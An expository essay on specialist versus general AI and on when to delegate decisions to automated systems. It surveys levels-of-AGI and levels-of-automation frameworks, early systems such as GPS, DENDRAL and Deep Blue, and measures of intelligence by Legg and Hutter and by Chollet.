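# Specialist and General Intelligence in Machines and Humans, and When to Delegate Decisions to Automated Systems

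## Specialist competence, general competence and delegation

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish specialist systems, which are competent within a bounded set of tasks, from general ones, which can handle or learn tasks that their makers did not foresee. Stockfish, a chess program, is a specialist. It plays chess better than any human but cannot play draughts, even though English draughts uses the same 64-square board. A person who plays both games badly would lose every chess game against Stockfish but has the more general competence, because they can also play draughts. This difference matters when people decide whether a machine should make a decision and how far it may act on its answer.

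A task is a piece of work with a recognisable standard of success, such as choosing a move, reading an X-ray or answering a complaint. The scope of a system is the range of cases and conditions for which its makers built and tested it, which is often narrower than the name of the task suggests. If a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays was tested only on adults, a child's X-ray is outside its scope, even though a hospital would describe the job in the same words. A specialist (or narrow) system is one whose competence is limited to a bounded set of tasks, however strong it is at them. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do, regardless of how well it does each one.

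*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a paper on what language models do well and badly, describes a practical sign of narrowness. If the context or instructions change a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well as it did. To make a chess engine play draughts, for example, a programmer must write new rules of movement and a new way of scoring positions, whereas a person can learn the game from a five-minute explanation.

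### Strength and breadth

How well a system does a task and how many tasks it can do are separate measurements. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use them as the two axes of a table in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts systems into levels. They measure performance, or how well a system does a task, by comparing it with people who already have the skill. For example, they would compare a program's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "competent" if it matches at least the median of those people, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "exceptional" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

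A calculator is an extreme specialist that beats everybody at arithmetic and does nothing else. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0 of their table because they do not count it as AI. Judged only by performance, it would belong at level 5 with superhuman narrow systems such as the chess engine Stockfish. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, is at level 4.

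An eight-year-old child, by contrast, scores low on strength because she is weaker than a skilled adult at nearly everything, but her competence is broad. She can follow a story, argue about bedtime, look after a rabbit and learn draughts in an afternoon. Much of her breadth lies in what she could learn, which a test of her current abilities would not measure.

A current general-purpose language model is a program that learned from a very large body of text. It is also broad, since it can answer questions, write code and draft letters, but its competence varies widely from task to task. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading models competent at short essays and simple coding but below that standard at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings are out of date, and mathematics would not be listed as a weakness today, but the unevenness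 remains. Such systems excel at some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder, a pattern many writers call jaggedness.

Because a general model's abilities are jagged, its rating can mislead people who rely on it. The rating describes how well the model does on most tasks, but it may do far better or far worse on the task at hand. Stockfish's rating doesn't have this problem, because it measures how well Stockfish plays chess, the only thing anyone would use it for.

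The table has only two columns, narrow and general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, records criticism of this by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025). Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argues that breadth comes in degrees and grades it from 0 to 5. A level 1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games. Level 3 spans domains that require different abilities, level 4 covers most domains of human thought, and level 5 covers all of them. A program that played every board game would be broader than Stockfish, but most people would still call it narrow, so the word covers a range of the scale with no sharp upper limit.

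Humans are the standard for "general", so artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human breadth of competence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that announces a human-level machine. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. The machine fails, and its makers reply that most people would fail too. The paper concludes that humans are not general intelligences. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since most people can do the sum with pencil and paper, and generality includes what a person can learn. But both this paper and *Generative AI vs. AGI* are right that it would be a strange coincidence if human breadth were the maximum. Definitions of AGI differ on whether a machine must already do the tasks or need only be able to learn them, and attempts to formalise the idea differ further.

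### Weak and strong AI

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things, and "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. Later writers used "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean specialist systems, and the question of whether a machine has a mind has since been confused with the question of how general its abilities are.

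A machine might do every office job without understanding anything in Searle's sense, and a very limited machine might have some conscious experience, since no one can show otherwise. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed method of detecting it in a machine. That seems the right choice for judging reliability. A patient deciding whether to trust a program's diagnosis needs to know how often such diagnoses are correct, and knowing whether the program understands anything in Searle's sense would not tell them that.

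### Delegation and its degrees

Delegating a decision to a system means letting it make the decision and giving it some authority to act on its answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast two financial adviser programs, one that can only recommend trades and one that can execute trades worth millions. The two could run on the same model and be wrong equally often, but a person has a chance to catch the first program's errors before any money moves.

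Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of delegation to a machine in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did this because people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. At the lower levels, the machine advises a person by listing options, narrowing the list or recommending one. Further up, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and one level above that, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest levels it acts alone and may report afterwards, and at the tenth it ignores the person entirely.

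Giving an operator a veto instead of requiring their approval reverses the effect of inattention. If the operator is asleep, an action that would have waited for approval now goes ahead.

Critics complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the scale's inventors never meant it to. A later refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, came closer to providing that help. It split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A hospital monitor might collect and interpret readings without human help but leave the decision and the injection to a nurse. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.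 The nurse who once took the readings now watches a screen, which calls for different skills.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems from 0 to 5 on breadth and on autonomy, meaning the capacity to act without outside direction. They did not find that broader systems had more autonomy.

| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
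| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as browser control | 3 | 3 |

These scores are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements of systems that newer ones have since overtaken, and four cases are weak evidence. Still, the specialist system that drives in traffic has the most autonomy of the four, and the chatbot, which could talk about almost anything, has the least. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a profile describes a system in a particular setting, so the same model's scores may change a good deal if it is connected to new tools or put in a new environment.

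As Morris and colleagues point out, greater capability makes new degrees of autonomy possible, and people still choose among them. They expect that a specialist system would have to be expert to serve as a consultant, doing substantial work when a person calls on it, whereas a general system could do so at level 1, the lowest level they give to any AI. Their reason is that general systems have jagged abilities, so one with a poor overall rating may be much better at some tasks, and people can use it for those. The argument works only if the user knows which tasks those are.

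Levels of automation describe who acts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, says that delegation also involves transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. When a bank lets a program handle loan applications, the task is to assess each applicant. Authority is the power to refuse one, responsibility is the duty to do the assessment properly, and accountability is having to answer for the result when a rejected applicant complains. Software can take over the task and, if the bank permits, the authority. Accountability is harder to transfer because nobody can sue or dismiss software, so in practice a person or a firm has to hold it. A bank that has not settled who is accountable has delegated badly, even if the program is accurate.

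The same paper lists features of a task that should affect how people delegate it. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever wrote it, while open-ended research takes a lot of human effort to assess. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. These features can matter more than facts about the delegate. It may be sensible to give a low-stakes, checkable, reversible job to a system with a mediocre record, and foolish to give an irreversible job that nobody can check to a system with a good record.

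### What a delegator can know in advance

Tomašev and colleagues say that trust should match the delegate's true capability, so the delegator needs to estimate how well the system will perform before delegating. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmark scores do not always predict performance in use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only competent in practice because most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best results.

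A second difficulty arises from training data, the examples from which a learning system derives its behaviour. AlphaGo's training data were games between strong human players, followed by games it played against itself. The cases a system handles in use can differ from those used to train or test it, which engineers call distribution shift. The child's X-ray in the hospital is an example, and a system's accuracy on adult patients does not guarantee accuracy on children.

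It would help if a system could identify which of its answers are doubtful. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about eighty of every hundred diagnoses it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A person can then take over the cases where confidence is low. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that generality requires. But according to Tomašev and colleagues, current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong.

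The makers of a specialist system can at least try to define its scope, test it within that scope and tell users not to use it for other cases, although they do not always state accurately where its competence ends. A general system is attractive because it has no such boundary, but this also means that no one can test it in advance on everything users will ask of it. How, then, does knowing whether a system is specialist or general help us decide which decisions to delegate to it?

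## Origins of the distinction in AI research

Early AI researchers set out to build general systems rather than specialists. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would handle many kinds of problem with a single method. Specialist programs became dominant only after researchers had seen how weak general methods were on real problems.

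### The General Problem Solver

GPS treated a problem as turning one expression into another using permitted rules. It used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the current expression with the target, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for a rule that could reduce that kind of difference. If the rule didn't fit the current expression, GPS set a subgoal of changing the expression until the rule fitted, and worked on the subgoal in the same way.

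*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a short summary of the theory, reproduces a logic exercise from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. The program has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". For example, this could mean turning "the shop is open, and if it has no bread it has cake" into "it has cake or bread, and the shop is open".

| Current expression | Difference from the target | Rule that GPS applied |
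|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The left half has "if" where the target has "or" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

GPS also made one false start. After the first swap, it tried a rule that converts between "or" and "and". That rule does not apply to an "if", so GPS would have had to remove the "if" first, which was no easier than the problem it was already working on. It dropped the attempt and tried the next rule.

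With different expressions and rules, the same procedure of setting goals and subgoals could work on geometry proofs or word puzzles instead of logic. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name in the 1950s, credited GPS in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) with being the first system to separate the structure of problem solving from the subject matter. He nonetheless thought that GPS had failed as a general problem solver, because problems do not generally take the form of turning one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them is hard to write as rules for transforming expressions.

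Before the General Problem Solver (GPS) could start on a problem, someone had to state it as expressions, rules and a table of differences, which is the hard part of most problems outside logic and puzzles. A parent deciding whether a child with a cough should go to school, for example, has no target expression to reach, and what she knows about coughs, the school and her child's habit of exaggerating is not a list of rewriting rules.

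### DENDRAL and the value of specialist knowledge

In the 1960s, a group at Stanford University began building DENDRAL, a program for one scientific task, working out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks up a chemical sample with an electron beam and measures the amount of each weight of fragment. A chemist then has to work out which arrangement of atoms would have produced those fragments in those amounts.

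In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg asked how broad a range of problems a program like theirs will attempt, and how good its answers are for the resources it uses. They called the first quality generality and the second expertness. These are close to breadth and performance, the two axes that Morris and colleagues used half a century later.

DENDRAL began as a general program within a narrow field, which in the 1971 paper was the chemistry of molecules without rings. One part of the program listed every plausible arrangement of a given set of atoms. Another part used a general theory of how molecules break up to predict the spectrum of each arrangement, and compared the prediction with the real spectrum. This worked for some small molecules, but the number of arrangements rises steeply with the number of atoms. The program produced too many candidates,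 and each took too long to test.

The group solved this by adding a third part, the Planner, which ruled out most arrangements before the search began. It used rules for particular chemical families, which the group had worked out with chemists. Ketones, for instance, contain a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom by a double bond, and together these two atoms weigh 28 units. The molecule tends to break on one side of this pair or the other. The pair can stay with the fragment either way, so the weights of the two possible fragments add up to the weight of the whole molecule plus 28. The ketone 3-octanone weighs 128 units and gives fragments of 57 and 99, which add up to 156. When the Planner found two peaks that fitted this pattern, along with some other signs, it limited the search to ketones that matched them. For 3-octanone, this cut 698 candidates to four, and DENDRAL ranked the correct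 one first.

The effect was larger for amines, which contain nitrogen and have many more possible structures. One amine with twenty carbon atoms had 14,715,813 possible structures. Rules for reading the mass spectrum cut these to 1,284,792, and data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, reduced them to one. Much of the improvement therefore came from better evidence, although the program needed specialist rules to interpret it. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that their specialised methods solved amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than their most general ones.

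Edward Feigenbaum summed up the lesson as "knowledge is power", meaning that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less because of the generality of its reasoning method. According to a catalogue note with his initials, this generalisation first appeared in print in the 1971 paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues. They also wrote there that DENDRAL was an expert on a few families of molecules, even compared with the best chemists, but performed "as a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry.

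Other groups followed the same approach and called the results expert systems. *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by Lindsay, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1993), describes the DENDRAL program as the first expert system for forming scientific hypotheses. By the time Feigenbaum published *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), building such systems was called knowledge engineering, and several of them had reached expert level in science and medicine.

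Feigenbaum's group kept some interest in generality and discussed a proposal known as the "big switch", in which a general problem solver is a collection of specialists plus some way of choosing among them. Its supporters pointed out that people solve problems poorly outside their own specialities, and that a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra. DENDRAL had a switch with a position for each chemical family, and a default position that called the slow general methods when no specialist was available. The group later wrote a program that derived rules for new families from the general theory of how molecules break up, so the theory was useful there chiefly for making specialists.

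### McCarthy's symptoms of missing generality

McCarthy gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality, but he couldn't write up his thoughts satisfactorily and never published it. When he tried again in 1986, he called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

One problem with AI programs was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced programmers to rewrite it completely, starting with its data structures. An earlier experiment by Richard Friedberg helps to explain why. Friedberg had tried to make a machine learn by changing its own program at random and testing the result. In principle this could produce any behaviour, but the machine learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy's explanation was that a small change in what a program does seldom corresponds to a small change in its text.

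The other symptom was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. People use one fact for many purposes. Someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to infer that two cars missed each other after hearing brakes but no crash. The expert systems of the time held their knowledge in a form that suited one job. The medical program MYCIN had many rules for identifying the bacterium behind an illness but no way to represent the fact that bacteria grow inside the body. Such systems also reasoned only about particular, named things. They could conclude that a jar was sterile once they had established that each bacterium in it was dead, but not that heating a sealed jar would kill all the bacteria in it.

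McCarthy wanted to write common-sense facts as sentences of formal logic, and he openly admitted that this was going badly. For example, the statement that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet set in concrete, and a critic can always invent more. By the 1980s logicians had found a way to write that a bird can fly unless something is abnormal about it, which allowed programmers to add exceptions later. That helped, but whenever McCarthy and others settled on a set of statements, they could still think of situations in which the statements were false. He concluded that there is no most general context in which to state a fact once and for all.

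### Hofstadter's forecast and Deep Blue

The view that programs were narrow because they lacked common sense suggested that the hardest intellectual tasks would stay out of reach until machines had it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, for example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might respond to the offer of a game by saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

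Deep Blue, the machine IBM built to play world champion Garry Kasparov, disproved the forecast by searching ahead. Suppose a program has two moves to choose from and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores each of the four resulting positions in pawns. After the first move it would be either five pawns ahead or nine behind, and after the second either one or two ahead. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth minus nine and the second plus one, and the program plays the second. A real chess program does the same many moves ahead.

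The Washington Examiner put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes a player has on average for a move. IBM's engineers wrote its method for scoring positions themselves, drawing on advice from chess books. Chabris recounts in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov lost to the machine in May 1997, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already declared the forecast disproved after the 1996 match, even though Kasparov won it. Deep Blue could only produce the next move, and Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* lists simple questions about chess that it could not answer, including what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Hofstadter had also changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said after the machine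 won the opening game in 1996, in remarks that The Spokesman-Review printed. He compared its play to flying without flapping one's wings.

Hofstadter's forecast assumed that a machine strong enough at chess would also have broad abilities, an inference that works fairly well for people. Anyone who can beat a grandmaster can also explain checkmate, because people learn chess with the same memory, language and reasoning that they use for everything else. Deep Blue got its strength from a fast search and a method for scoring chess positions, neither of which could help it discuss poetry. We therefore need to know how a system does a task before we can treat its skill at that task as evidence of broader ability.

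Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. He believed Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, ask what kind of opponent he was facing and look for its weaknesses. A year later this was no longer enough to win. Davis had allowed for that possibility, but maintained that a reasoner who can abstract in this way is far more adaptable than one who cannot. The two matches give him some support, since Deep Blue did not adapt itself to Kasparov as he had adapted to it. IBM's engineers made the improvements between the matches.

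The victory also embarrassed people who had not made Hofstadter's mistake. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling his AI students a year earlier that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. His error suggests that knowing a task does not require general intelligence doesn't help much in predicting when a specialist system will master it.

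McCarthy was unimpressed for a different reason. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*, he described the match as both the end of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. Researchers had once hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics. McCarthy complained that they had instead behaved like geneticists who spend their careers breeding fruit flies for racing and end up with very fast flies but not much science.

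### "Narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence"

Researchers argued about generality for decades before they had settled terms for general and narrow systems. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the phrase at the time. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil introduced "narrow AI" to describe systems that carry out particular intelligent behaviours in particular settings.

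The term AGI caught on after it was independently coined a second time. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel expected that title to cause trouble and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but could find nothing better. The name described a goal, since nobody had such a machine or an agreed design for one. It did not specify how general a system has to be to qualify.

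In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky used a comparison with animals to explain "artificial general intelligence" when the term was still becoming established. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn the other's skill, whereas a human who watches them can learn both. Deep Blue, like the bee, was limited to one task, chess, and could not play draughts or drive a car.

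Bees do learn some things, such as where to find flowers, so the comparison slightly understates their abilities. But it identifies the difference correctly, since people are not born knowing how to build either structure. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, and claimed only that it applies much more widely than that of other animals. They also argued that such breadth makes a system's safety harder to verify.

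### Whether narrow success is progress

When a specialist program does something impressive, its makers often present it as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, called this the first-step fallacy. It assumes that simple programs and human intelligence lie on one continuous path, so that any improvement to a program brings it closer to human intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

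Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, restated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The mistake it describes is the first of four fallacies that she says lead people to expect general AI too soon. She noted that enthusiasts had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a first step toward general AI. In her view, these enthusiasts overlooked the obstacle of common sense, which McCarthy had been unable to write down.

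DENDRAL's history supports Dreyfus on a small scale. When Feigenbaum and colleagues moved from ketones and ethers to amines, they first tried to extend the techniques that had just succeeded, but found them "grossly inadequate" and had to design a new Planner. If success with one family of molecules did not carry over to the next, there was little reason to expect it to carry over to medicine or driving.

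Hofstadter later took the opposite view of the record. He had thought that machines were hundreds of years from anything like a human mind, but in an interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* he said that the defeats of Kasparov and then of leading Go players had given him pause. Machines were reaching goals he had considered unreachable, and he thought the pace was accelerating. A run of victories like this is evidence that people are getting better at building machines for difficult tasks, but not that any of those machines is broad. Deep Blue's scoring method, for example, was of no use to the programs that mastered Go. Sometimes, though, a method works for several tasks even if the finished system does not. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although it needed separate training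 for each.

Language models provide the strongest evidence against Dreyfus and Mitchell. The basic training of these models is a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. The skills that help with this task are extremely varied, though it looks even narrower than chess. A system needs some geography to predict the word after "the capital of France is". Being able to add helps it predict the end of a worked sum, and having followed the plot helps it predict the name after "the murderer was" in the last chapter of a detective story.

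OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was an early sign that systems could acquire such skills in this way. It was trained only to predict text from web pages. OpenAI tested it on answering questions about a passage and reported that it matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on the test's more than 127,000 practice examples. It did poorly on other tasks, such as translating into French. Later models were larger, trained on more text, and competent at far more tasks.

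A defender of Dreyfus can reply that predicting text was never a narrow task. People write about nearly everything they do, so a system that learns to predict their writing practises thousands of tasks. Companies also train models further on tasks such as coding exercises and on people's ratings of answers, so prediction alone does not account for the breadth of current models. Both points are fair, and Dreyfus's criticism of Deep Blue still stands. But a defender who makes them also concedes that one training task can lead to broad competence if it exercises enough different skills. Whether a narrow success counts as progress then depends on what the system had to learn to achieve it, which cannot be determined in advance from Dreyfus's argument.

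Language models have also largely relieved both of McCarthy's symptoms. A user can give a model a new task by describing it in a sentence, without anyone rewriting the program, and the model can apply much the same everyday knowledge to whatever the user asks next. In 1986 McCarthy wrote that he might be discouraged from pursuing logic if people with other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality. He also mentioned researchers who thought a machine could hold its knowledge purely as examples and extend it by analogy, and he wished them good fortune in working out the precise mechanisms. Language models do learn from examples, but researchers still cannot explain precisely how a model gets from its examples to a particular answer. They therefore cannot infer the range of a model's abilities from its design and have to test it.

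## Defining and measuring generality

Any test covers only a sample of the tasks a system might face. Measuring generality from test results therefore requires deciding which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, and whether a system gets credit for tasks it cannot yet do but could learn. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which is one reason they disagree about whether even people have general intelligence.

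### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most inclusive measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula that covers every environment whose rules a computer program could describe.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an agent that records past results can discover this.

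The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

Here π is the agent and Υ, a capital upsilon, is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves how much it counts.

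The weights must be uneven, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. For example, nearly everyone would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

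Suppose there were only three environments, chess and two easy ones, all with unrealistically short programs. A chess specialist gets full marks at chess and nothing elsewhere. A simple learner gets half marks in the two easy environments and cannot play chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
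| Pressing the two buttons alternately pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The learner scores eighty times as much as the specialist. A real description of chess would take far more than ten bits, so the gap would be much larger. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

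Nobody can calculate the full sum exactly. Finding K for an environment would mean running every program in order of length until one gave the right description, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A short program still running after a year might be about to give the description or might run for ever. So even after finding a program that works, a researcher cannot, in general, prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can produce estimates that approach the true value but can never establish how close they are. In practice, a tester would have to try the agent in a finite sample of simulated environments.

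Legg and Hutter thought an uncomputable definition was still worth having. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which no one can check completely either. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good one because developers can similarly build a system that passes a fixed set of AI benchmarks without being generally intelligent.

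The choice of weights is harder to defend. K depends on the programming language. If a language had a built-in command for the rules of chess, the chess environment would have a very short program and Deep Blue's score would rise. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, although they expect this to matter little for highly capable agents if the language is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are also unsuitable for choosing a delegate, because the simplicity of an environment does not determine how often anyone will meet it. A hospital, for example, needs a system that does well with its patients, who are complicated.

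### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejected a single scale for all possible tasks. He argued that a measure needs a definite scope, and that the tasks people deal with are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. He also thought skill was the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like without making it able to adapt to anything new.

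One way to do so is to write the knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue. Another is to supply enough practice. A program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could beat everyone at that game but would be no better at any other. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

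Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within some range of tasks, given what it started with and how much practice it had. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure the system needed. Chollet's version also gives credit for difficulty, which is greater when the test differs more from the practice.

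Suppose two programs start with only the rules of draughts and both reach the standard of a good club player, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. They are now equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent. If it turns out that the first program's programmer had given it a book of good openings, the comparison is unfair, because some of its skill came from the programmer.

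To compare machines with people fairly, Chollet proposes using only tasks that rely on knowledge people seem to be born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four kinds of such knowledge: expectations about physical objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. Such a test cannot use words, arrows or chess pieces, since people have to learn what those mean. Chollet designed ARC, a set of grid puzzles, on this principle.

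He also distinguished degrees of generalisation, meaning the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones:

- A program that has worked out every position in noughts and crosses has no generalisation, because nothing in the game can be new to it.
- A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen has local generalisation.
- A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee has broad generalisation, because its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen.
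- People have extreme generalisation, because they can take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before.

Chollet judged in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the third of these degrees. That was before language models could attempt almost any written task on request. It is difficult to establish whether these models generalise broadly or have only been trained on a wider range of tasks, because the answer depends on which tasks were new to them. Chollet wanted test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, so that nobody could build in the answers. But language models learn from much of the internet, and their developers often cannot tell whether a given task was in the training data.

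*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people intuitively mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition. His formal version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so no one can calculate it exactly.

Legg and Hutter had already objected to including efficiency in the definition of intelligence, though they were thinking of computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Someone deciding whether to delegate might make a similar argument about training examples. If a program reads X-rays accurately, a hospital has no reason to care that it needed a million examples where a trainee needs a few thousand.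 The difference matters if the hospital gets a new type of scanner, because the program may then need another million.

### Doing a task and learning it

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks that humans can do, or all important tasks that humans can do. For example, OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so its definition is about doing important tasks that humans can do. Chollet's definition is about learning tasks that humans can do.

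Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on learning as well as doing, so it is only half right to group them with those who define intelligence by doing. An agent in their framework starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn in order to earn rewards, so its score partly reflects how quickly it learns.

In an example that Legg and Hutter use for another purpose, one agent finds an action that earns 0.9 points a round and keeps to it. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points a round, and then earns 1 point a round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. If the job lasts 100 rounds, it makes sense to choose the agent that can already do it. The learner is the better choice for a job that lasts much longer, or one that keeps changing so that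 the first agent's fixed action stops earning points.

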